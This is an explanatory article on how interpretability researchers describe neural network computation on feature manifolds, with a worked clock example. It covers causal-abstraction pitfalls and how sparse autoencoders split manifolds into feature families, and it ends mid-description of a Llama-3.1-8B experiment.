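# How to describe neural network computation on feature manifolds: coordinates, geometry and groups of features

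## Feature manifolds and four formats for explaining what a network does with them

A feature manifold is a curve or surface among a neural network's internal states along which one quantity varies, such as the hour of the day, the month of the year, or the number of characters so far on a line of text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, have found feature manifolds in many models. They describe what a network does with them in four main formats: a formula that gives the network's internal state for every value of the quantity, a rule of arithmetic such as "adds 3", a picture of shapes that turn and line up in space, or a diagram in which many small detectors share one labelled box. All four may fit the same computation, but one may be much more useful than another for predicting the network's output, changing it, or catching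 an error in the description.

### Inside a transformer

The networks are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for each token at every layer. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has one dimension for each number in the list. Activation space has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in the largest.

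*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives an account of this machinery that later interpretability work builds on. For each token, the network keeps a running sum called the residual stream, which is the token's starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. Each layer multiplies this sum by a matrix to get its input, then adds its output back to the sum. The stream itself computes nothing. Its axes have no particular meaning, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same behaviour. Interpretability researchers therefore look for directions and shapes in activation space rather than studying individual entries of the vector.

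Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and Elhage and colleagues split each head's work into two separable parts. The QK (query and key) part matches tokens by turning the current token's activation into one vector and each earlier token's activation into another. The larger the inner product of the two, the more weight that earlier token gets. The OV (output and value) part determines what the head copies from the weighted tokens and in which directions it adds the result to the current token's stream. For example, if the question is what time it will be three hours after nine, a head at the last word might match on "nine" and copy the hour into that word's stream.

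A layer also contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which consists of neurons and works on one token at a time. In the simplest design, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function (such as one that turns negative values into zero), multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the stream.

### Features, dictionaries and attribution graphs

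A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. On the simplest account, each feature has its own direction in activation space. The usual general statement of this account is the linear representation hypothesis. As *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes it, an activation is a sum of several directions, each encoding one concept, and a linear map can recover any concept's value from the sum.

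Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), pointed out that the common wording of this hypothesis conflates two claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that the network represents two features at once by adding their vectors, and a more intense feature by a longer vector. Olah considers linearity much the deeper property, and it is compatible with features that form curves. Each point on a curve can define a ray from the origin, along which the intensity grows but the meaning stays the same. Finding that a network represents the hours on a circle therefore refutes one-dimensionality for hours but not linearity.

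Researchers don't know a network's features in advance, so they learn a sparse dictionary of them from its activations. The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder. It multiplies an activation *x* by a matrix and sets negative results to zero, which gives a long list of coefficients *z*. It then rebuilds the activation as *zD*, where each row of the matrix *D* is one direction in the dictionary. Training minimises the squared error ‖*x* − *zD*‖² plus a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero, so only a few directions contribute to each reconstruction. Researchers name each direction based on the texts where its coefficient is high.

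These dictionaries can be enormous and still leave things out. Anthropic trained one with 13 million features, which included some neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but Olah noted that the model could answer questions about individual street intersections. A learned dictionary may not be necessary within MLP layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the neurons themselves make as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder does.

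An attribution graph shows the features active on a single prompt as nodes, with arrows for how strongly each feature excited or inhibited the others and, at the end, the predicted token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) compares it to an execution trace, a record of which variables a program computed in one run and what it computed them from.

### Manifolds and their dimensions

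The size of a feature manifold can be described by the number of intrinsic coordinates needed to locate a point on it, or by its ambient dimension, which is the number of dimensions of the smallest flat space that contains it. For example, the tip of a clock's hour hand traces a circle. The hour alone gives the tip's position, so the circle has one intrinsic coordinate, but it needs a plane to contain it, so its ambient dimension is two. If the circle is bent out of the plane, the hour still gives the position, but the ambient dimension rises to three.

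Inside a network, the clock face would sit at some tilt in a space of thousands of dimensions. Networks can also use more dimensions for a curve than its basic shape requires. The curve on which Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the character count has one intrinsic coordinate but takes up about six dimensions. Olah had suspected something like this. Neighbouring points on a gentle curve have nearly parallel vectors, which makes them hard to tell apart, and extra bends separate them. Researchers usually look at activations through their principal components, the few directions along which the points vary most. Olah therefore warned that even if the first few components show a clean shape, the rest may be part of the geometry rather than noise.

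A manifold can have more than one intrinsic coordinate. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a representation of the night sky in seven open models of 32 to 235 billion parameters. They put 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 phrases each, such as "the closest constellation to X is". They then tried to predict each object's true position from the top eight principal components, using a linear fit to all the other objects. This worked tolerably well in six of the seven models, where the fit explained 65 to 85% of the variance at the best layers, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. The shape is a sphere, which has two intrinsic coordinates in three ambient dimensions. A flat star map would have a coordinate that jumps at the map's edge, and they ruled it out because they found no trace of that coordinate in those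 components.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the models do with this sphere. The sphere fades on prompts that are not about closeness in the sky. The model that failed their test, gpt-oss-120b, yet places more than 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked for coordinates. So finding a manifold does not yet explain any computation, and a model can have the knowledge without the manifold being prominent.

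A shape in the activations might be several separate features rather than one manifold. The twelve months, for example, might be twelve features. Olah suggests continuity as evidence for a manifold. If the activation for "midnight on Tuesday" lies between those for Tuesday and Wednesday, the network probably represents the days continuously. Engels, Michaud and colleagues use a statistical criterion in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if it is the sum of two statistically independent features, or a mixture of two features that never occur together, and count only features that are not reducible as truly multidimensional. The circles of weekdays and months that they found in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B scored well on this criterion.

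The evidence does not fully justify the word "manifold". In geometry, a manifold is a space that looks flat and smooth when magnified enough, without kinks or crossings. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their use of the word is "partly convention". They assume the strict definition holds, but whether real activations satisfy it is an open problem. For the months of the year, for example, a researcher has twelve clouds of points and draws the smooth curve through them. Not everything in a network is curved, either. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that in one layer of the model Qwen 3.5, much of the structure is one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated shapes. It also reports that the dominant concepts are often roughly linear, while the geometry around them is not.

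The idea is older than language models. Vision networks contain curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curves at one orientation and together cover every orientation. In the brains of mice, place cells each fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and boundary cells fire when it is at a particular distance from a wall. In each case, separate units represent a continuous quantity by dividing its range into overlapping stretches, which interpretability researchers now call tiling. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features that track the number of characters in a line to both the curve detectors and the brain cells. They add that these features cover wider stretches as the count grows, as the brain's number-sensitive cells do, but they acknowledge that the analogies are imperfect.

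### "Three hours after nine" in four formats

Suppose a network represents the twelve hours as points on a circle in activation space, in the same order as on a clock. It has to compute the time three hours after nine.

The parametrized family is a function that maps any hour to the network's activation for that hour. A single formula with a sine and a cosine is enough to describe the whole circle. In this format, the network's computation starts at the function's value for nine and ends at its value for twelve. The function also has a value at 9.5, so this description implies a claim about the activation for half past nine, even if nobody has tested it.

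A description of the computation in terms of an intrinsic coordinate doesn't mention vectors. The hour is 9, the component adds 3 modulo 12, and the hour is now 12. "Modulo 12" means that the count starts again after 12, so the same rule takes 11 to 2. This is by far the shortest of the descriptions, but it doesn't specify where in the network the hour is represented, and it would be the same if the hours lay on a spiral or in a lookup table.

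A geometric description includes the circle again but leaves out the arithmetic. The component rotates the circle by a quarter turn, which moves the point for nine to where the point for twelve was. This shows why the step works equally well from every starting hour, and why a single matrix can perform it, since rotation is linear.

Building a grouped node requires a sparse dictionary. Suppose the dictionary has eight features for hours, each responding to one stretch of the dial, such as eight to ten. Together they tile the circle and form a feature family. The attribution graph for this prompt shows two of them active on "nine", another feature active on "three hours after", and arrows from all three to the features that respond around noon. A researcher merges the two features active on "nine" into a node labelled "starting hour", and those around noon into a node labelled "resulting hour".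 The resulting diagram has three boxes and is easy to read, but it covers only this prompt. For "three hours after ten", the researcher has to compute a new graph and check whether the same boxes still fit.

The clock only illustrates the formats, and at least one real model works differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, which represents hours, weekdays and months on circles, answers questions of this sort by ordinary base-10 addition and then converts the sum back to an hour or a month. Someone who had seen only the circles would very likely have guessed that the model computes the answer by rotation.

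### Tests for prediction, intervention and checking

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the field's standards as still evolving, so anyone comparing the formats has to choose their own tests.

An explanation supports prediction if it implies something that could turn out false about an untried input or an unexamined part of the network. This is close to falsifiability in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which means that a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove the claim wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) goes further and makes falsifiability part of the definition of a mechanistic explanation. That definition also requires the explanation to concern the network itself,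 refer to real entities inside it, and identify the causal process that leads to the behaviour.

In the clock example, the prediction "the network will answer twelve" is falsifiable but worthless, because anyone who can tell the time could make it without looking inside the network. *Pando* (2026) accounts for this in how it scores interpretability methods. Its models follow a known decision tree, so the correct explanation of their behaviour is available for comparison, and a method earns credit only for how much it improves predictions of unseen behaviour over those an investigator could make from the model's inputs and outputs alone. For the clock, a useful prediction would concern half past nine, the hours on which the network makes mistakes, or a component not yet found. Gurnee and colleagues made a prediction of this last kind when they found one attention head that bends the character-count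 curve and correctly inferred that there had to be others.

An explanation used to guide an intervention needs more detail, because it has to specify what to change, by how much, and what result to expect. On the imaginary clock, rotating the final activation by a further quarter turn should change the answer from twelve to three. The path also matters. Linear steering moves activations along a straight line, so going from nine to three takes them through the centre of the dial, where there is no hour. Manifold steering moves them around the rim instead.

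Lee and colleagues list ways that interventions on supposed features go wrong in practice. Some interventions affect several behaviours at once, and others work on one input but fail on a similar one. Often several distinct features appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to identify the real cause. An intervention can also fail to distinguish between whole explanations. If an experimenter changes "nine" to "eleven" in the question, a network that rotates a circle will answer two, but so will a network that adds 11 and 3 to get 14 and then converts 14 to 2. To tell the explanations apart, the experimenter has to intervene on something that only one of them contains, such as the intermediate 14.

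An explanation passes the test of human checking if someone other than its author can find out whether it is wrong, using data and an amount of effort that the author has stated. This is stricter than legibility, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as being simple enough for a researcher to inspect, name, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. The same work warns that a feature with a beautiful display of example texts may have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. A box labelled "starting hour" is legible, but to check it an outsider needs the list of features inside it, the texts on which each one responds, and the reason for merging those features and no others. To check the geometric picture, the outsider needs to know which two or three directions out of thousands the author chose to plot.

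Stating the effort matters because it can be large even for experts. Gurnee and colleagues had dozens of features that all seemed vaguely related to line breaks. They were able to tell these features apart only by testing them on specially constructed documents, not by reading the example texts.

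## What theory says about translating one format into another

On the imaginary clock, three of the four formats are parts of a single equation, and a small table of numbers connects that equation to a family of discrete features. But most curves don't allow the same translation, and a researcher who can choose the coordinates freely can make almost any description fit.

### The formats as equations

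Bhalla and colleagues write an activation *x* as a sum of points on several manifolds:

*x* = Σ *f*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ)

Here *m*ᵢ is a position on manifold *i*, and the function *f*ᵢ gives the vector for that position. The sum includes only the few manifolds that matter for the current token. For "nine o'clock on Tuesday", one term might be a point on a circle of hours and another a point on a loop of weekdays. If every manifold is a ray, each term is a fixed direction times a number, and the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Each manifold lies in a flat subspace. If the dimensions of these subspaces add up to more than the dimension of activation space, the subspaces must overlap, which interpretability researchers call superposition. Bhalla and colleagues use the formula as a model and don't claim that networks obey it.

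For one manifold with one intrinsic coordinate *t*, the parametrized family is a function *g*(*t*). On the clock it is

*g*(*t*) = cos(30°·*t*) *u* + sin(30°·*t*) *v*

where *u* and *v* are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space that point at twelve and at three o'clock. Now suppose that a component of the network multiplies its input by a matrix *W*, and that

*W g*(*t*) = *g*(*t* + *d*) for every *t*.

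The function *g* is the parametrized family, the change from *t* to *t* + *d* is the transformation rule, and the matrix *W*, which rotates the plane of the clock by *d* times 30 degrees, is the geometric picture. A reader who knows *g* can work out the rule from the matrix, or what the matrix does to the circle from the rule. The rule alone doesn't determine which of the thousands of dimensions the matrix acts on. In a real network the result often lies on a second curve *h*, in a later layer, and the condition becomes *W g*(*t*) = *h*(*t* + *d*). In either case the condition must hold for every value of *t*, so it fails if *W* sends even one hour to the wrong point.

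### One feature with two dimensions, or two features

The circle of hours takes up two dimensions, so one could also count it as two one-dimensional terms in the sum. That is legitimate if the feature is reducible. Engels and colleagues test this by rotating and shifting the cloud of points that the feature produces on ordinary text, then splitting its coordinates into two parts, *a* and *b*. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift either makes *a* and *b* independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*), or divides the cloud into two groups that never overlap, with *b* equal to zero throughout one of them. Their example of independence is the latitude and longitude of a place. Their example of the second case, a mixture, is a set of dog breeds with one direction per breed.

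The hours are not reducible, because when the first coordinate of a point on the circle is 1, the second has to be 0, and no rotation removes the dependence. Real data are noisier, so Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no criterion with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between *a* and *b* over all rotations, where mutual information measures how well one can be predicted from the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin flat band. A truly multidimensional feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

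They then restate the superposition hypothesis to say that an activation is a sum of many irreducible features, each with a few dimensions. The features lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and only a few are active at once. Because the features still add, this version keeps the part of linearity that Olah considered deeper in the note for Anthropic.

Both scores depend on the texts as well as the network. If a corpus mentioned only twelve o'clock and three o'clock, the hours would be two points on a line and would count as reducible, even with the same network weights. The criterion therefore helps a researcher decide how to write the sum, but it can't show that later layers process the circle as a single unit.

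### The clock with numbers

We measure angles clockwise from twelve, so each hour spans 30 degrees. In this example, the network's dictionary has four features, centred on twelve (0 degrees), three (90), six (180) and nine (270). Each feature's direction points at its own hour, and the feature's activity is the cosine of the angle between that hour and the current one, or zero if the cosine is negative.

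Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees. The "nine" feature is 30 degrees away and has activity 0.866. The "twelve" feature is 60 degrees away and has activity 0.5. The other two are silent. In coordinates where the first axis points at twelve and the second at three, the reconstruction is

0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.866 × (0, −1) = (0.5, −0.866)

which is exactly the point at 300 degrees. This works for every time of day, including those between the hours. The "twelve" and "six" features between them hold the positive and negative parts of the first coordinate, and "three" and "nine" do the same for the second.

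Geometrically, adding one hour is a rotation by 30 degrees. The new first coordinate is 0.866 × 0.5 − 0.5 × (−0.866) = 0.866, and the second is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.866 × (−0.866) = −0.5. The point (0.866, −0.5) lies at 330 degrees, which is eleven o'clock.

In terms of features, the same step is a table of how strongly each input feature excites or inhibits each output feature. The entry for each pair is cos(output angle − input angle − 30°).

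| Output feature | from "twelve" | from "three" | from "six" | from "nine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "twelve" | 0.866 | −0.5 | −0.866 | 0.5 |
| "three" | 0.5 | 0.866 | −0.5 | −0.866 |
| "six" | −0.866 | 0.5 | 0.866 | −0.5 |
| "nine" | −0.5 | −0.866 | 0.5 | 0.866 |

At ten o'clock, only the columns for "twelve" (activity 0.5) and "nine" (activity 0.866) contribute. The output for "twelve" is 0.433 + 0.433 = 0.866, and for "nine" it is −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5. The outputs for "three" and "six" are −0.5 and −0.866, which the final step sets to zero. The table therefore gives the same result as the rotation, since these are the correct activities for eleven o'clock, which is 30 degrees from twelve and 60 from nine.

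The translation between geometry and features is exact here, but the geometric description needs only one angle, while the feature description needs sixteen numbers. With ten features, it would need a hundred. Not every dictionary divides a circle this neatly, and Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about when a small, fixed group of features captures a whole manifold.

Translating into the fourth format loses information. An attribution graph for ten o'clock shows only the active features, so it contains four of the sixteen interactions. The strong inhibition between opposite features, −0.866, never appears in the graph of any whole hour, because no whole hour has a feature active in the input and its opposite active in the output. Merging the active features into two nodes, "starting hour" and "resulting hour", and summing the arrows between them gives a single arrow of strength 0.433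 + 0.433 − 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.366. This arrow has the same strength for one o'clock, four o'clock and seven o'clock. A reader can derive the grouped node from the rotation, but to recover the rotation from the node they need the list of features inside it, their directions and their activities.

### Which curves can slide along themselves

A rotation matrix moves the clock's circle along itself, so that every hour lands on the next. For most curves no matrix can do this. Suppose the network represents twelve at (1, 0), three at (0, 1) and six at (−1, 0), but nine at (−0.5, −0.5). The steps from twelve to three and from three to six determine all four entries of a 2×2 matrix, and that matrix sends six to (0, −1) instead of to nine.

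In general, a matrix on *k* dimensions has *k*² entries, and requiring it to move each of *n* points to the next imposes *n* × *k* conditions. For twelve hours on a bent loop in three dimensions, that means 36 conditions on nine entries. If every hour had its own dimension, a matrix that shuffled the axes would always work, so the difficulty comes from packing many values into few dimensions.

In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues derive a case in which a single matrix can still slide a curve along itself after the curve is packed into fewer dimensions. They consider *n* vectors around a loop, where the similarity of any two depends only on how many steps apart they are. The similarities then form a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. The packing into *k* dimensions that best preserves this matrix keeps the *k* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.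 The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are Fourier components: a constant, a cosine and sine that go round once per loop, a pair that goes round twice, and so on. Moving every point one step along the loop only rotates each cosine-sine pair within its own plane, so the step doesn't mix kept dimensions with discarded ones if both members of each pair are kept. The packed curve is therefore a combination of several circles, and the matrix slides it along itself by rotating the first circle by one step's angle, the second by twice that angle, and so on.

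Packing causes an effect called ringing. Giving each of the twelve hours a similarity of 0.5 with its neighbours and zero with all the others takes eleven dimensions. Keeping only five (the constant, the first pair and the second pair) gives the cosine similarities in the third column below. The last column shows the similarities for the plain circle, which has two dimensions.

| Hours apart | Intended | Five dimensions | Plain circle |
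|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.03 | −0.87 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.15 | −1 |

In five dimensions, the similarity drops below zero as two hours get further apart and then recovers, so opposite hours are slightly alike again. Cutting the high frequencies out of a sharp click produces the same effect. But the extra dimensions also make neighbouring hours easier to tell apart than on the plain circle.

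A continuous curve can have a sliding matrix for every *d* only if it solves a linear differential equation, *g*′ = *Ag*. The only closed loops that do so are sums of circles or ellipses that run at whole-number speeds. A straight line can slide too, if the component may add a constant. But a network often has to compare two positions, which an attention head does with an inner product. Gurnee and colleagues explain that on a line the inner product multiplies the two numbers, so the result keeps growing and has no peak where the positions match.

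Ringing alone does not prove that a sliding map exists. Gurnee and colleagues also simulated points on a sphere that attract their neighbours and repel all others. The resulting curves ring too, but in general no matrix slides them along themselves. The evidence is better for the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where attention heads apply an approximate sliding map. Fourier components explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most possible. The fit is imperfect because the spacing along the curve changes as the count grows, so *W g*(*t*) = *g*(*t* + *d*) can hold only approximately.

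*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proposes that similarity depends only on separation because of patterns in the text. If how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the co-occurrence statistics have the same symmetry as a circulant matrix, which leads to circular representations. The paper's formulas for the resulting shapes agree well with simple word-embedding models, which learn only from such co-occurrences. Language models learn from much more than that, so the formulas give a reason to expect circles in them but don't prove that they occur.

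### What distance along a curve might mean

For a transformation rule to be meaningful, a step of one hour should correspond to something in activation space. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) propose that it corresponds to length along the manifold. They define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two of them. The distance between two hours is measured the shorter way around the clock.

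The theory rests on two hypotheses. The first is that values correspond one to one, and continuously, with directions in activation space, so a cycle of values produces a loop and an interval produces an unbroken curve. The second is that, for values close together, the cosine similarity between their directions is a smooth, decreasing function *q* of the squared distance between the values. Together, these hypotheses imply that the length of any path on the manifold equals the length of the corresponding path among the values multiplied by the constant √(−2*q*′(0)).

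The proof uses the fact that the squared gap between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. For a small distance *d*, the similarity is about 1 + *q*′(0)*d*², so the gap is about √(−2*q*′(0)) times *d*. Adding up such small gaps along a path gives its length. On the clock, times that are *d* hours apart have similarity cos(30°·*d*), or about 1 − 0.137*d*² for small *d*. The constant is therefore about √0.274, or 0.524 per hour, and twelve hours give 6.28, the circumference of a circle of radius one.

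The theory also gives a reason for the curve to bend. A gentle arc is enough if later layers only need to read *t* linearly. If they also need to read *t*², *t*³ and so on up to *t*ᵖ linearly, the curve can provide all of these by winding through *p* + 2 dimensions.

Modell and colleagues tested the proposal on colours and calendar dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. They measured length along each manifold in steps between neighbouring points. The length between two dates rose in proportion to the number of days between them, with a correlation of 0.97. The support was weaker for colours. The years lay along their curve in almost perfect order, but the length between two years was not proportional to the number of years between them, because recent years were too far apart.

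Modell and colleagues then relabelled each year as log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation rose to 0.99. On this scale the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. A model could plausibly spread out the recent past, and the release date at least was not tuned to the data. But they adopted this scale after the first one had failed, and some scale will always fit, because labelling each point by its length along the curve gives a perfect fit by construction. Their result therefore supports the theory only to the extent that the label is simple and justified independently of the plot. They also note that the text embeddings fit only after projection onto a few principal components, though the discarded ones often show clear structure, and that a single wrong hop between neighbours can badly distort the lengths.

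### A rule needs a fixed coordinate

The freedom to relabel is a problem for every transformation rule. If we replace *t* with *s* = 2ᵗ, "adds 3" becomes "multiplies by 8", although the matrix and the curve are the same. The problem is worse on a cycle. Suppose a lookup table sends each hour to another in no sensible order, but passes through all twelve before returning to the start. If we number the hours in the order the table visits them, the table "adds 1, modulo 12".

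A rule is therefore informative only if something other than the rule fixes the coordinate. The input can fix it, as when *t* is the number of characters on a line or the hour named in the question. A second component can also help to fix it. If one component adds 1 and another adds 3 under the same numbering, the second must have the same effect as the first applied three times. A lookup table with an arbitrary order would be very unlikely to pass that check.

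The geometric picture doesn't depend on how we number the points, but it does depend on how we scale the axes of the plane. Stretching one axis turns the circle of hours into an ellipse. A matrix can still move every point along the ellipse, but that matrix is no longer strictly a rotation.

One can also relabel whole variables in a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two circuits that take two pairs of items and return true if both pairs match or neither does. The first circuit compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results. The second compares only the first pair, computes the final answer from all four items, and copies it to the output. A reversible relabelling of the second circuit's variables turns it into the first. But an experimenter can set "the first pair matches" in the first circuit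 by fixing one value, whereas doing so in the second requires replacing the functions that compute two of its variables.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the map between a network's variables and an algorithm's is in general not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions does not determine where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is represented. Two researchers can therefore both be right about a rule and still disagree about which dimensions represent the hour.

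### Flexible maps fit almost any algorithm

Causal abstraction is the usual framework for testing claims that a network carries out an algorithm. An experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the activation from the second run into the first, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm's output would if the matching variable were swapped. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Because networks rarely store a variable in just a few neurons, the experimenter first applies a reversible function, called the alignment map, to the activation, then makes the swap in the new coordinates and maps the result back.

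Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The theorem needs four further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. No layer may give two inputs the same activation. For every output, each layer must have some activation that produces it. And the algorithm's steps must fit into the network's size and order of computation. The theorem holds because the alignment map can carry out the algorithm itself. It can tell inputs apart because each has its own activation, and it can send every swap to an activation with the right answer because some activation produces each answer.

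This also happened in practice. The task was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the algorithm first checks the order of the names. With a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched Pythia language models of every size from 31 to 410 million parameters while their weights were still random. After training, the match was weaker for the two smallest models, which never learn the task. Linear maps gave more sensible results, coming close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, in line with that model's performance on the task. On a task about equal pairs, non-linear maps reached a match of over 80% on a small random network.

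For any twelve distinct activations, there is a smooth, reversible map that places them on a circle in any chosen order. So if a researcher found a circle by fitting such a map, the claim that the network rotates the circle is empty.

Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. They advise researchers to use linear maps where there is reason to think the feature is linear, and otherwise to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled way to balance the two.

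Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and hold that a network does implement every such algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that few of these algorithms explain anything, because a good explanation should predict behaviour on untried inputs. For example, a child who compares pairs of shapes and faces by the general method should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. An algorithm supports such predictions only if the network itself sorts new inputs into the right variables, and a contorted map gives no reason to expect this. This reply seems right, and it implies that however well a map fits, the algorithm must also be tested on new inputs.

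The 2025 theorem does not apply to linear maps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that these can also give misleading results. Suppose one direction in activation space separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and another, unrelated direction makes the next verb plural. A linear map can combine the two into one coordinate. Swapping this coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman then changes "is" to "are", as if the model derived grammatical number from gender. They prove that invertible linear maps can do this whenever the two directions separate their cases cleanly enough, and that under stricter conditions pure rotations can do it too.

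Sutter and colleagues also give a more worrying case, which a researcher might well believe. In two-digit addition, a natural algorithm has a variable for whether to carry a one. They could not find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B with a rotation alone, but they could with a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions, and swapping the variable changed the answers by ten as predicted. Yet when they deleted those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% both before the deletion and when they deleted two random dimensions instead. This is strong evidence that the model was not using those dimensions, though not quite proof, because models sometimes compensate for missing parts.

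They also offer a geometric check. The unmodified activations for a genuine feature already lie in the regions that produce the matching outputs, whereas those for a parasitic feature all lie in a neutral zone, and the output changes only when the intervention pushes them out of it. On the clock, this would mean checking that later layers already produce the output for ten from the unmodified point for ten.

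This algebra can't establish which description fits a trained model. If the hours lie evenly on a circle, there is a matrix that adds three hours, but the network's weights may not contain it. Llama-3.1-8B has the circles but still adds in base 10. Feucht and colleagues therefore test a candidate algorithm on the model itself. They treat the algorithm as a causal model and search for a low-dimensional subspace in which swapping activations reproduces its outputs.

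## How sparse dictionaries break a manifold into feature families

The imaginary clock's dictionary reproduced every hour exactly with four evenly spaced features. Real dictionaries are trained only for accurate reconstruction with few active features. Bhalla and colleagues found that these trained dictionaries spread manifolds over many more features than necessary. A researcher who wants to treat such a family of features as one object must first find out which features belong to it.

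### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues say a dictionary captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of features reconstructs every point on it to within a chosen error. The group can have at most as many features as the manifold's ambient dimension, which is two for a circle and three for a sphere. These features act as coordinates, so a reader needs all of their activities to work out a point's position. If a circle represents the hours of the day, for example, no single feature stands for a particular hour.

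If a dictionary has extra features, they can tile the manifold instead. In shattering, each feature responds to its own stretch of the curve, with little overlap, as when twelve features each cover one hour on a circle of hours. In dilution, the features' ranges overlap heavily, so several fire at every point, and no small group can represent the whole curve. The reconstruction can be equally accurate in all three cases, so a researcher can't tell from a low error which one has occurred.

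Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about when capture is possible. Suppose the manifold lies in a flat *k*-dimensional subspace, and *k* of the dictionary's directions span that subspace. Suppose also that no two directions in the dictionary are too similar, with the absolute value of the cosine between any two below 1/(2*k* − 1). If the full dictionary reconstructs the manifold with a small error, those *k* features alone reconstruct it with an error of the same order.

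The condition on similarity is strict. For a circle the limit is 1/3, so every pair of directions must be at least 70 degrees apart. For a curve that spans six dimensions the limit is 1/11, so they must be at least about 85 degrees apart. A single pair of near-duplicates in the dictionary violates the condition.

The theorem also assumes an idealised encoder, which builds each reconstruction by repeatedly adding the direction that best explains the remainder. A trained autoencoder only multiplies by a matrix and applies a threshold, so it may miss the right group even if the dictionary contains it. The idealised encoder can also use negative amounts of a direction, which a standard autoencoder can't. With non-negative activities, two perpendicular features reach only the quarter of the clock between them, which is why the clock needed four features. Because "twelve" and "six" point in opposite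 directions, even that simple dictionary violates the theorem's condition.

### A test on shapes with known answers

To see what training does in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds of eight types: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed each at a random tilt in a 128-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding points from a few manifolds at a time (four in the test data). They then trained autoencoders with 512 features on these sums, allowing 3 to 25 features to be active at once.

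For each manifold, they picked features one at a time, each time taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. They then measured how well the chosen features alone reconstructed that manifold's part of the activation. Reconstruction was best when the autoencoder could use about four features at once. With fewer, the manifolds were split across unrelated groups of features. With many more, redundant features fired at every point and diluted the representation.

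Four active features is surprisingly few. The eight types of manifold have an average ambient dimension of about 2.6, so capturing four manifolds at once should take ten or eleven active features. Even the best autoencoder therefore can't have fully captured all four manifolds. The groups of features were easiest to tell apart with about 8 to 16 active features, which is closer to the expected number.

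### Years, days and temperatures in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then collected activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for sentences that differ mainly in one value, such as an age, temperature, colour code or year. They trained autoencoders of five designs, which differ mainly in how they keep most features inactive. Each autoencoder had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and most had 64, 128 or 256 active at once.

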